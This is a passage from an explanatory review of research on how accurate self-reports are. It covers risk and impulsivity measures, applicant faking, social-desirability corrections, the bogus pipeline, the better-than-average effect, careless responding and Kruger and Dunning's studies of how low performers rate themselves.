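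Dang and colleagues illustrate this with research on people high in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). These traits were unrelated to performance on highly reliable empathy tasks but correlated strongly with a self-rated lack of empathy, which suggests that such people can read others' feelings but aren't inclined to empathize. Measuring both the traits and the lack of empathy by questionnaire weakens this evidence, because people who are willing to admit to one unattractive quality may simply be willing to admit to another.

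#### Risk preference

Risk-taking offers the best test of the two explanations, because researchers have given the same people many measures of it. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin complete 39 measures in a day. Of these, 22 were questionnaire scores for willingness to take risks and attitudes to risk, and eight came from questions about how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The other nine came from tasks, most of which paid real money. In one, players pump up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it bursts. A subgroup of 109 people repeated everything after six months.

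| | Willingness questionnaires | Frequency questionnaires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with willingness questionnaires | .20 | .13 | .06 |
| Average correlation with frequency questionnaires | .13 | .18 | .03 |
| Average correlation with tasks | .06 | .03 | .08 |
| Correlation with own repeat after six months | .68 | .65 | .46 |

The tasks hardly agreed with one another. When Frey and colleagues ranked all participants on every task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages were close to what random ranking would produce. The questionnaires were steadier. A general score for risk preference, calculated from what the measures had in common, correlated at .85 between two tests six months apart, but it reflected the questionnaires and almost nothing from the tasks.

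Low reliability cannot explain most of the gap. With average reliabilities of .68 and .46, a willingness questionnaire and a task that measured exactly the same thing should correlate at about .56. Correcting the observed correlation of .06 for unreliability raises it to about .11. Frey and colleagues corrected the correlations pair by pair and the gap remained, although the correction greatly inflated some values because certain tasks were so unreliable.

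Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with far more data in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covered 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. They estimated reliability at .61 for willingness questionnaires, .60 for frequency questions and .25 for tasks. Correlations between different types of measure were around .10 or lower. Differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures were of the same type and concerned the same part of life, such as health or investment, mattered much more. Dang and colleagues' second explanation therefore seems more important than their first, at least for risk.

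The advantage of questionnaires in these studies may be overstated, because frequency questions are self-reports too. Their agreement with willingness questionnaires could partly come from people wanting to seem consistent, or from a mistaken self-image that shapes both sets of answers. Frey and colleagues argue that bias alone cannot explain the agreement. In a meta-analysis on impulsivity, a related trait, informants' ratings correlated at about .5 with questionnaires and about .1 with tasks.

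New studies continue to find the same pattern. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* used the stop-signal task, in which people respond quickly but must hold back when a signal appears. Task scores were largely unrelated to questionnaire answers. For most pairs of task and questionnaire scores that were not clearly related, the analysis gave moderate evidence that no correlation existed.

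### Predicting life outcomes

When two measures disagree, researchers can also check which one better predicts an important outcome. Frey and colleagues cite evidence that self-rated impulsivity and self-control predict teenage pregnancy, drug use and financial security better than tasks do. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study of students in low-income French schools, found that questionnaires also predicted better than a task, contrary to what researchers had expected. The best predictor was a questionnaire that teachers filled in.

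Broader evidence comes from studies that question people about their personality and follow them for years. Psychologists have worried that some of the links between personality and later outcomes exist only in particular samples, or arise because people with different personalities also differ in background. Beck and Jackson (2021), in *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction*, tested this using individual data on 171,395 people from ten long-running studies. They examined 14 personality characteristics and 14 later outcomes in health, relationships, education, work and society. After they matched people on background, the characteristics still predicted the outcomes, and the links varied little between kinds of people or studies.

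These predictions are more useful for some outcomes than for others. In *Who Does Well in Life?*, a test of cognitive ability correlated at .34 with income and .40 with wealth, while the correlations for the five personality traits ranged from .04 to .20 in size. Even with a correlation of .20, someone in the upper half on a trait has only about a 56 percent chance of being in the upper half for income. Personality predicted well-being better than the test did. Emotional stability, for example, correlated at −.75 with negative feelings.

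But people rate their own well-being too, and a questionnaire item about staying calm resembles one about rarely feeling upset. A correlation as high as .75 in size is probably due in large part to this overlap and to errors shared between the questionnaires. The modest links with money are better evidence for self-ratings of personality, because earnings are at least different in kind from feelings.

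Stankov (2023), in *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*, is more sceptical, arguing that the evidence poorly supports using the five broad traits to predict life outcomes and that psychologists should look for other ways to assess personality. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* accepts that traits predict outcomes but notes that little is known about why. Studies often ignore the possibility that circumstances also change personality. Conscientious people may be more likely to hold a steady job, but a steady job may also make someone more conscientious. A self-rating can be accurate whether the trait is a cause or a result of the person's situation.

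### When a record is the better judge

A weak correlation between questionnaire answers and recorded behaviour shows that the two measures rank people differently, so researchers cannot substitute one for the other. It doesn't show which is wrong, because errors in either can weaken the correlation. Both may be wrong, or each may accurately measure something different.

Records also contain errors. A phone log may count an app running in the background as use, and a television monitor registers a set that is on even if nobody is watching. People may also behave differently when they know a device is tracking them. Parry and colleagues acknowledge such problems but still expect logs to be less biased than memory. That seems right for amounts of time, provided that the device records all of the behaviour and covers the same period as the question. In about a fifth of the studies of sitting,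 the device and the question did not cover the same period.

A record is especially useful for relating a behaviour to people's feelings or opinions about themselves, because it keeps the same person's biases from affecting both sides of the comparison. Records also measure ability better than self-ratings do. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, found negligible correlations between how well people say they recognize others' thoughts and feelings and how well they do it in tasks. Many published studies use the questionnaires to measure this ability, and the distinction between peak and typical behaviour doesn't justify that use. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* reports an even worse result for a questionnaire about how well people keep track of their own thinking. Its internal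 consistency was high (.86), but people who rated themselves higher were worse on some measures of telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Years of memories are a better guide to how a person usually behaves than a few minutes in a laboratory, even though some of those memories are inaccurate. Laboratory tasks can still be useful for tracking changes within one person. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which people repeatedly did a short task that required them to hold back a response. A person's performance at a given moment predicted their snacking over the next hour, although people who did better overall did not snack less than others.

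Self-reports also supply details that devices miss. An inclinometer can show that someone sat for two hours, but not whether they were watching television or playing the piano.

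## Experiments on how answers become distorted

Comparisons with test scores and phone logs show how much people's answers differ from an outside measure, but not how the errors arise. Experiments can help explain the errors, because a researcher can vary one condition, such as who will see the answers, and check whether the scores change.

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps, and errors can occur at each one. For example, a survey might ask "How often do you lose your temper?" and offer the options rarely, sometimes and often.

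1. People work out what the question means. One person counts swearing at a printer, while another counts only shouting at someone.
2. They search their memory. A row last week comes to mind more easily than one last spring.
3. They form a judgement. Nobody recalls every episode, so people fill the gaps with a general impression of themselves as calm or irritable.
4. They fit the judgement to the options. Losing one's temper twice a month may be "sometimes" to one person and "often" to another. At this point people may also change their answer because of who will read it.

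### Answering when something is at stake

The simplest experiment on the last step asks people to answer the same questions twice, first honestly and then as if they wanted something, such as a job. In *Testing the Level of Social Desirability During Job Interview on White-Collar Profession*, university students did this with two scales that measure how flatteringly people describe themselves, and they scored higher when they imagined a job interview. If no student got the same score both times, the test statistics imply that about three quarters of the students raised their score on each scale.

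Experiments that instruct students to fake show that people can do it, but real applicants may behave differently. Researchers usually report the difference between two groups as d, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) compares job applicants with non-applicants across 33 studies. Applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (d = .45), emotional stability (.44), openness (.13) and extraversion (.11). A d of .45 puts the average applicant above about 67 percent of non-applicants. For some jobs, such as sales, the gaps were largest on other traits, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the traits they think the job requires.

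However, applicants and non-applicants are different people, and conscientious people may apply for more jobs. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) avoided this problem by pooling studies that tested the same people twice, once when the result could affect their selection and once when it could not. A test provider's summary, *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (ITB Academic Tests, 2026), puts the increase under high stakes at .59 standard deviations for conscientiousness and .44 for extraversion. Applicants therefore inflate their answers by roughly half a standard deviation on the traits that employers value most.

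Some people exaggerate a lot and others not at all, so faking adds noise as well as bias and changes how applicants rank. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues measured the effect on validity in 80 pairs of samples. In each pair, one group answered honestly and the other was either applying for a job or had been told to fake. The correlation between personality scores and the criterion was 64 to 72 percent as large in the second groups as in the honest ones, so a correlation of .20 would fall to about .13 or .14. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, also found consistently higher validity when little was at stake.

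Some validity remains, and ITB Academic Tests suggests a reason. Working out what a selector wants and adapting to it takes skills that may also help in the job or course. The scores may then predict performance partly because they measure something other than the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

### Anonymity, wording and the fake lie detector

If people distort their answers to impress a reader, anonymity should stop them. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 experiments, published from 2017 to 2021, on ways to reduce socially desirable answers among adults in Western countries, excluding job interviews.

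| Method | Experiments | Experiments in which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiving wording | 18 | 18 |
| Asking people to be honest | 5 | 4 |
| List experiment | 29 | 15 |
| Changing the mode, such as web instead of interviewer | 16 | 8 |
| Randomized and similar techniques | 19 | 8 |
| Fake lie detector | 3 | 1 |
| More anonymity | 4 | 0 |

Extra anonymity had no clear effect in any of the four anonymity experiments. In one of them, some participants met the experimenter several times, worked with the cubicle door open and collected their payment in person. Others worked behind a closed door, never saw an experimenter and received their payment under a random code. One reason for the lack of effect may be that people already assume they are anonymous in many studies, especially online, so promising anonymity changes nothing. Removing a human interviewer does more, since half of the experiments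 on how questions were asked found an effect, and most of those compared interviews with questionnaires that people filled in alone.

List experiments hide individual answers. People in one group read four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one. If the groups average 2.1 and 2.3 respectively, about 20 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers cannot tell which people agree, so the method can estimate how common a view is but cannot score a person. Zaal and colleagues cite an estimate that a list produces about 14 times as much noise as a direct question.

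Forgiving wording has the best record, but all 18 experiments on it come from only four papers, and 12 of them from one paper. In one experiment during a lockdown, the forgiving question began by acknowledging that some people had kept up their usual activities, and it offered "only when necessary" as an answer as well as yes and no. More people admitted to breaking the rules than when asked the plain question. But someone who went out once for bread might honestly answer no to the plain question and "only when necessary" to the forgiving one. Without a record of what people did, a higher rate of admission doesn't prove that the answers were more accurate.

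Asking for honesty has a mixed record outside the review. A 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the start instead of the end, and several government agencies adopted the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* reports five new experiments with 4,559 people and a direct repeat of the original study with 1,235. The researchers, who included the original authors, found that signing first had no effect.

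Success also depended on the topic. The methods worked in 21 of 28 experiments about health, but in none of the five about personality. This may be because people may knowingly hide how much they drink, whereas a flattering answer about their own kindness may be sincere, in which case a promise of secrecy won't change it.

#### The bogus pipeline

The bogus pipeline, which Jones and Sigall introduced in 1971, tests whether people are hiding something by leading them to believe that a machine can detect lies. In a recent version, an experimenter taped sensors to the participant's cheek and wrist, switched on a machine with lights and pretended to calibrate it, though it measured nothing. Believing in the machine should not improve anyone's memory, so if answers change, people were probably misreporting on purpose.

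Smoking gives the clearest test, because researchers can tell people that a breath or saliva sample will show whether they smoke. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley, in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, pooled 30 comparisons of how many people admitted to smoking regularly with and without this procedure, known as the bogus pipeline. The effect was very small, with a weighted d of .05 (confidence interval .01 to .09) and an unweighted d of .13.

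Averages like these greatly understate the effect on smokers, because they include non-smokers, who have no smoking to admit. In the six comparisons that used a chemical test to leave out non-smokers, d was .31, compared with .02 in the other 24. The effect also seemed to depend on how convincing the procedure looked. A spoken explanation alone had no effect (.01), a video had some (.22), and a live demonstration had a very large one (1.16), although the last figure comes from a single group of 15 people.

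In *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, Roese and Jamieson (1993) looked beyond smoking at 31 studies and found a reliable effect overall. Results for alcohol and drugs are less consistent. According to *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, the procedure has mostly not raised adolescents' reports, but in one experiment pregnant women were nearly twice as likely to report drinking when they expected their answers to be checked. Deliberate concealment seems to distort answers most when an admission is embarrassing and many respondents have something to admit.

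### The better-than-average effect

Most people also rate themselves favourably when they have nothing to gain. In 1976–77, about a million American students taking the SAT, a university entrance test, compared themselves with their peers. Around 60 percent rated themselves above average in athletic ability, 70 percent in leadership and 85 percent in getting along with others. The tendency to rate oneself above average is called the better-than-average effect.

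*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples with 965,307 participants. Its measure, dz, is the distance between the average self-rating and the point that means "average", divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. When people rated themselves and the average person separately, dz uses the gap between the two ratings instead. The overall dz was 0.78 (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). If ratings follow a bell curve, dz can be converted into the share of people who rate themselves above average.

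| Studies | dz | Share rating themselves above average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78 | 78% |
| Personality traits | 0.89 | 81% |
| Abilities | 0.51 | 69% |
| Easy abilities | 1.10 | 86% |
| Hard abilities | −0.52 | 30% |

More than half of a group can be above average if a few very low scorers pull the average down. This can't happen with percentiles, and studies that asked people for their percentile still found an effect (dz = 0.62).

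The figure for abilities is less secure than the one for traits. Zell and colleagues recalculated their results under several assumptions about how often journals had rejected unfavourable findings. Under the most severe assumption, the effect for abilities fell from 0.51 to 0.09, while the overall effect was still 0.50.

People seem to believe their flattering ratings. Zell and colleagues describe studies in which participants were willing to bet money that they would outscore others, and paying for accurate predictions did not remove the bias. The bias is a group average and reveals little about any one person, since many people who claim to be above average are right. It also contributes to the Dunning–Kruger graph by raising the self-ratings of both low and high scorers.

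#### Vague traits and hard tasks

One explanation for the effect, which David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg argued for in 1989, is that people define vague traits in their own favour. "Sensitive" may mean noticing when a friend is upset, or loving poetry, and each person can choose the meaning that suits them. "Neat" has fewer possible meanings. Students placed themselves further above average on vague traits than on clear ones. In a further experiment, students who used their own criteria to judge a trait rated themselves more favourably than students who were given fixed criteria.

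So everyone in a group can claim to be above average and be right by their own definition. This also fits the higher dz for personality than for abilities, since personality terms are usually vaguer and harder to check.

A wish to feel superior cannot explain why people tend to rate themselves below average at hard things like juggling or computer programming. Justin Kruger proposed in 1999 that people think mainly about their own skill and neglect everyone else's. On this account, people rate themselves above average at using a computer mouse because they forget that others find it easy too, and below average at juggling because they forget that hardly anyone can do it. Researchers who repeated Kruger's work in 2022 found the same pattern, though with smaller effects. The reversal on hard abilities in the meta-analysis comes from only seven samples, but each rated both easy and hard abilities,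 so differences between groups of people cannot explain it.

Self-ratings are thus not always too high. Their direction depends partly on the difficulty of whatever the researcher happened to ask about.

### Comparing oneself with different people

When a question names no comparison group, people usually judge themselves against those around them. A student who works six hours a day may feel lazy at a demanding university and diligent at a less demanding one. This reference-group effect can hide real differences between groups, because the members of each group compare themselves with one another.

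In 2002, Steven Heine and colleagues tested whether self-ratings depend on whom people compare themselves with. Experts on culture agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning they give more weight to the group, but ordinary self-rating scales did not show the difference. When the researchers changed the comparison group people had in mind, the expected difference grew. They also found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds living in one country, who are more likely to share a standard of comparison, than between people in different countries.

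Cultures may also differ in how much people flatter themselves. In 11 samples that Zell and colleagues compared directly, the better-than-average effect was 0.98 for European Americans and 0.40 for East Asians. But in the three samples that measured traits East Asian cultures value highly, such as loyalty and cooperation, the effect was about the same in both groups.

Anchoring vignettes help correct for respondents' differing standards. Respondents use the same scale to rate themselves and several fictional people, such as Anna, who misses half her deadlines, and Ben, who misses one a year. The researcher then scores each respondent by where their self-rating falls among their ratings of the characters.

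| | Rating of self | Rating of Anna | Rating of Ben | Adjusted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 3 | 2 | 4 | Between Anna and Ben |
| Second respondent | 4 | 4 | 5 | Level with Anna |

One respondent can give a higher self-rating than another despite having a lower position, because they apply a more lenient standard. Researchers can adjust for this by asking respondents to rate fictional characters as well as themselves. Gary King and colleagues used this method in 2004 to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, but they also rated the fictional characters generously, and the adjustment reversed the order of the two countries.

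The method made much less difference to personality ratings. In 2012, René Mõttus and colleagues had people in 21 countries rate their own conscientiousness and that of 30 fictional people. Ratings of the characters were similar across countries, and adjusting for the small differences hardly changed the countries' ranking. The technique also assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to strangers, which the better-than-average effect makes doubtful.

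### Agreeing with everything and not reading the question

Some distortions, such as the tendency to agree with any statement, have little to do with self-image. Reverse-worded items cancel out this tendency in the total score, but some people overlook the reversal or get confused by negatives. Neal Schmitt and Daniel Stults showed in a simulation published in 1985 that if about one respondent in ten misses the reversal, the reversed items can appear to measure a separate trait.

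Besides adding noise, careless answers can make unrelated problems appear correlated. Suppose that two rare problems, such as gambling and sleepwalking, are unrelated. Honest respondents, 90 percent of the sample, average 1.5 on a five-point questionnaire about each. The other 10 percent click at random and average 3 on both. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.5, the two questionnaires will correlate at about .45 in the whole sample, because the careless respondents score higher on both.

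Reverse-worded items don't remove this false correlation, since random clicking still averages 3, but they do help identify careless respondents. Someone who strongly agrees both that they are tidy and that they are disorganized has probably not read the questions. Researchers also insert items such as "Please choose 'disagree' here" and exclude people who fail them. Using a single check may also exclude honest people who made one slip, so researchers often look for several signs together.

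### Forced choice and correction for flattery

A forced-choice questionnaire is meant to prevent faking by making people choose between equally flattering statements. An applicant might have to say whether "I keep my promises" or "I make friends easily" describes them better. Someone who exaggerates one strength therefore can't also claim the other.

Experiments and meta-analyses have found smaller gains from faking on forced-choice questionnaires than on ordinary ones, although some of the meta-analyses had methodological weaknesses. Applicants can still work out which statement matters more for the job. With simple scoring, everyone's trait scores also add up to the same total, so the results show whether a person is more reliable than sociable but not whether they are more reliable than somebody else. Newer statistical models reduce this problem but make scoring more complicated. *Faking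 on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), a review of remedies for faking, concludes that many of them involve practical or statistical trade-offs.

Another approach is to let people exaggerate and then try to measure by how much. Social-desirability scales contain statements that are admirable but rarely true, such as "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught." The designers assumed that people who agree with many of these are lying, and that researchers could use their scores to correct their other answers. But some people really do obey the law, and their scores can't be distinguished from those of liars.

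Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, tested these scales against behaviour in economic games such as the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another. High scorers on the scale should be less generous than others if they are mostly liars, and more generous if they are mostly virtuous. Across 41 samples with 8,980 participants, the correlation between scale scores and generous behaviour was .04 (.07 when the game was hypothetical and .02 when real money was at stake). Lanz and colleagues think the scales probably capture a mixture of self-flattery and real virtue, and advise against using them.

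The scales also react unevenly to pressure. In the study of job interviews above, 58 real candidates for legal professions averaged 96 on a scale of deliberate impression management, about 1.3 standard deviations above the matched controls' average of 71. But in *Are the results of questionnaires measuring non-cognitive characteristics during the selection procedure*, medical school applicants who believed a questionnaire counted towards admission scored 13.42 on such a scale, and those who knew it was for research scored 13.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups did differ on other questionnaires, so the scale failed to detect a distortion it was meant to detect.

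Correcting for social desirability may therefore achieve little. Suppose that a self-rating correlates at .30 with some behaviour and at .40 with a social-desirability scale, and that the scale correlates with the behaviour at the .04 that Lanz and colleagues found. Statistically removing the scale from the self-rating and the behaviour raises their correlation only to .31. Similarly, a 1996 meta-analysis by Deniz Ones and colleagues found that removing social desirability left the validity of personality scores for predicting job performance practically unchanged. *Over-Reporting in Handwashing Self-Reports* reports the same for handwashing, which people clearly exaggerate. The tendency to give desirable answers explained so little of the exaggeration that correcting for it would have improved the reports' accuracy only negligibly.

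## Experiments on how low performers rate themselves

The distortions described so far can affect people of any skill level. Low performers may have another problem, because someone who doesn't know enough to notice their mistakes will think they did well. Kruger and Dunning tested this idea in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), which reports four studies of Cornell University students. They divided the students into quartiles by test score and compared how each quartile rated itself.

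### The four studies at Cornell

In Kruger and Dunning's first study, 65 students and eight professional comedians rated how funny 30 jokes were. Kruger and Dunning left out one comedian whose ratings didn't agree with the others'. They scored each student by how closely the student's ratings correlated with those of the remaining comedians, and asked the students to estimate their own percentile for recognizing what is funny. The average estimate was the 66th percentile. The 16 students in the bottom quartile were at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 58th, while those in the top quartile placed themselves too low.

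Humour is hard to test as a skill, since a student who disagrees with seven comedians may just have different taste. The other three studies used questions with right answers. In the second, 45 students answered 20 questions from a guide to the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In the third, 84 students judged whether the underlined parts of 20 sentences were grammatical. In the fourth, 140 students solved ten logic puzzles about cards. After each test, the students estimated how many questions they had got right and where they ranked among their classmates.

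| Test | Quartile | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (20 questions) | Bottom | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Top | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (20 questions) | Bottom | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card puzzles (10 questions) | Bottom | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Top | 90 | 79 | 10.0 | 8.9 |

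Students in the bottom quartile overestimated their rank by 40 to 51 points on these tests, and their scores by 3.7 to 5.2 questions. Kruger and Dunning called these students "incompetent" only in comparison with their classmates. They acknowledged that regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern, but argued that it could not explain why low scorers misjudged themselves by so much more than high scorers.

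### The dual-burden account

Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that low performers make more mistakes and are also less able to notice them, because the knowledge needed to answer a question correctly is often the same knowledge needed to recognize a correct answer. Someone who doesn't know that "between you and I" is bad grammar will write it and see nothing wrong with it when checking their work. People generally choose the answer that seems best to them, so they assume they chose well unless they have evidence otherwise.

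If this is right, low scorers should also have trouble judging other people's answers. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited the bottom and top quartiles back and gave each student five classmates' tests to mark. The bottom quartile's marks had an average correlation of .37 with the real scores, compared with .66 for the top quartile. Over the five tests, the bottom quartile's marks were off by a total of 17.4 points and the top quartile's by 9.2. For the bottom quartile, that is about three and a half questions per test.

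The researchers had told the students that the five tests reflected the range of scores in the whole group, so marking them gave the students useful information about where they stood. The students then looked at their own tests again and gave new self-ratings. The bottom quartile did not lower their estimates, and if anything raised them slightly.

#### Teaching low scorers to see their mistakes

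The card puzzles tested the account more directly. Each puzzle shows four cards and a rule. For example, the cards might be A, 7, B and 4, and the rule might be that any card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Participants choose the cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule holds. Here the answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Many people choose the 7 instead of the 4, but nothing behind the 7 could break the rule.

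After the test and the first self-ratings, a random half of the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, while the other half did an unrelated task. All the students then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and rated themselves again.

Before the training, the 19 bottom-quartile students in the trained group thought they had solved 5.3 puzzles on average. Afterwards they thought they had solved 1.0, which was not significantly different from their true score. They also lowered their estimated percentile from 51 to 32. The 18 untrained students in the bottom quartile did not change their estimated percentile and raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3. On average, trained low scorers correctly judged whether 9.3 of their ten answers were right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for untrained low scorers.

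This is the best evidence in the paper because students were randomly assigned to receive the training. The training came after the test, so it could not have changed anyone's score, and regression to the mean cannot explain why only the trained students revised their estimates. Lack of knowledge was therefore one cause of the low scorers' overestimates.

But the puzzles were an unusual test. The bottom quartile got almost all of them wrong and the top quartile got all of them right, so most of these students seem to have used one method throughout. Teaching someone the right method would then show them almost all their mistakes. On an ordinary grammar test, where mistakes have many different causes, ten minutes of teaching would expose far fewer. The experiment shows that missing knowledge can produce large overestimates, but not how much of the pattern on other tests it explains.

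#### The limits that Kruger and Dunning set

Kruger and Dunning expected the account to apply only where knowing how to do something is nearly the same as being able to do it, as in grammar and logic. Many basketball coaches understand the game well but cannot dunk, and they know they can't. In an interview, the University of Michigan's *Why we think we know more than we do*, Dunning makes the same point about his own golf: he has little doubt about his ability because he can hear his ball hitting the trees.

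To overrate themselves, people must also know enough to think they can answer at all. Few people who speak no Slovenian believe they can translate Slovenian proverbs. Kruger and Dunning did not test topics like this, but they expected people to rate themselves accurately on them or, if anything, too low.

They also named likely causes of overestimation besides missing knowledge, including wishful thinking, flattering definitions of ability and selective memory. The three higher quartiles placed themselves too high as well, by an average of about 6 points, which the dual-burden account does not explain.

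Kruger and Dunning were puzzled that students had not learned from years of marked essays that their grammar was weak. One possible reason is that people seldom tell others they are bad at something. Another is that failure is easy to explain away, because success requires skill, effort and some luck, and lacking any one of them is enough to fail. Other researchers dispute the account that low performers lack the skill to recognise their own errors, and the subtitle of *Skill and self-knowledge* calls its results an "empirical refutation" of it.

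### Misjudging one's score and misjudging one's rank

A percentile estimate combines two guesses, one about one's own score and one about everybody else's. A student who correctly believes they got 14 questions out of 20 right will still rank themselves too low if they wrongly think most classmates got 16. Kruger and Dunning believed that low scorers misjudge their ranks because they are wrong about their own performance, while high scorers do so because they are wrong about other people's. People who find a test easy tend to assume it was easy for everyone, an example of the false-consensus effect.

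The marking exercise after the grammar test supports this explanation. Top-quartile students raised their estimated ranks after marking five classmates' tests but did not change their estimated scores, so seeing weaker work changed only their view of the class.

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, measured the two errors separately in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008). They used the three 1999 tests in the table above and a university psychology exam. Students had also guessed the average score on all four.

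| | Bottom quartile | Top quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 33% | 89% |
| Estimate of own score | 66% | 83% |
| Average score of all students | 61% | 61% |
| Estimate of that average | 70% | 74% |

Ehrlinger and colleagues estimated statistically how students combined their guesses of their own score and the average student's score when ranking themselves. Each extra percentage point that students gave themselves went with an estimated rank about 1 percentile higher, and each extra point they gave the average student went with a rank about 0.56 percentiles lower. The researchers then replaced each guess in turn with the true figure to calculate how students would have ranked themselves if they had known it.

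Low scorers placed themselves at the 58th percentile on the tests, but their actual average was the 13th. If they had known their own scores, they would have placed themselves at the 28th. Knowing the class average would have raised their estimate to the 63rd, because they had overestimated how well others did. Most of their error therefore came from misjudging their own answers, although correcting for this would still have left their estimate 15 points too high.

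The results for high scorers are less clear-cut. They put themselves at about the 74th percentile but were at the 88th. Multiplying their average errors by the same weights suggests that overestimating other people lowered their self-rankings by about 7 points and underestimating their own scores lowered them by about 6. By this rough calculation, false consensus accounts for only half of the gap. On the first logic test, top scorers guessed the class average almost exactly (64 percent, against a true 65) but still ranked themselves 18 points too low.

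All of this assumes that people would use the true figures in the same way as their guesses, and the trained students in the card experiment give some reason to doubt that. They believed they had solved only one puzzle in ten but still put themselves at the 32nd percentile, apparently because they thought many classmates had done just as badly.

### Whether the least skilled are the most confident

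The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* contrasts the graph from the 1999 humour study with a curve of confidence against competence that illustrates the effect more often online but is not based on any data. In popular versions of the curve, confidence rises sharply to a peak among people who know very little, falls as they learn more, and then slowly recovers. Many people take the Dunning–Kruger effect to mean, as this curve suggests, that the least skilled are the most confident.

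Low scorers think they are much better than they are, but they usually don't think they are better than the people who outscore them. On all three of Kruger and Dunning's tests in the first table, low scorers gave themselves a lower rank than high scorers gave themselves, by 6 points for logic, 9 for grammar and 26 for the card puzzles. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*, points out that self-ratings rise from each quartile to the next, and that Dunning and Kruger never claimed the opposite.

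The closest thing to an exception is the estimated scores on the first logic test. The bottom quartile thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly and the top quartile 14.0, so the two groups were equally confident even though the top quartile had answered seven more questions correctly. With only 11 and 13 students in the two groups, the difference of 0.2 is meaningless.

The original paper, "Unskilled and Unaware of It", may have encouraged the misreading that the least competent people are the most confident. It opens with a man who robbed two banks with lemon juice on his face, believing that it made him invisible to cameras, and its introduction quotes Charles Darwin's remark that "ignorance more frequently begets confidence than does knowledge". The students in its studies tended to rate themselves somewhat above average whatever their score, so those in the bottom quartile greatly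 overestimated themselves.

### Real exams and payment for accuracy

Students who take a short test for extra credit may not care much how they did. Ehrlinger and colleagues therefore asked 124 students to rate themselves at the end of a real 40-point psychology exam. The bottom quartile scored 22.2 on average but thought they had scored 30.4, and they placed themselves at the 61st percentile when they were actually at the 15th. The top quartile scored 34.8 and estimated 32.9.

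The team also studied a debating tournament in which debaters did not learn their results until after six preliminary rounds. Fifty-eight debaters guessed after each round whether they had won. Those in the bottom quartile, judged by the scores they received, thought they had won 59 percent of their debates but had won 22 percent. The best debaters were also overconfident, thinking they had won 95 percent when they had won 77 percent, but they estimated the judges' scores almost exactly.

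Doctors and medical staff show a similar pattern. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of how well physicians judge themselves, counts medicine among the fields where researchers have found it. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite studies of medical students' interviewing skills and laboratory technicians' job knowledge.

Perhaps low scorers know how badly they did and prefer not to admit it. If so, rewarding accuracy should lower their estimates. Ehrlinger and colleagues tested this in three experiments. The table shows how the bottom quartile ranked themselves in each, with the rewarded and unrewarded groups combined.

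| Participants | Test | Reward for accuracy | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 competitors at a gun club | Gun safety and knowledge | $10 | 11 | 64 |
| 57 students | Logic | $100 for the exact score | 14 | 59 |
| 42 students | Logic | None, but an interview with a professor | 17 | 64 |

The shooters had handled firearms for an average of 34.5 years, and almost all owned one. They rated their confidence in each answer, and some were offered $10 if their average confidence came within 5 percent of their actual score. The offer did not make them more accurate. Low scorers who were offered the money placed themselves higher than low scorers who were not.

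In the second experiment, students saw the hundred-dollar bills before they gave their estimates. Nobody guessed their score exactly, and only two came close enough to win a smaller prize. In the third experiment, some students expected a professor to question them for five to ten minutes about the reasons for their answers. Expecting this made them slightly more confident, and it raised low scorers' estimates of their own rank more than other students' estimates.

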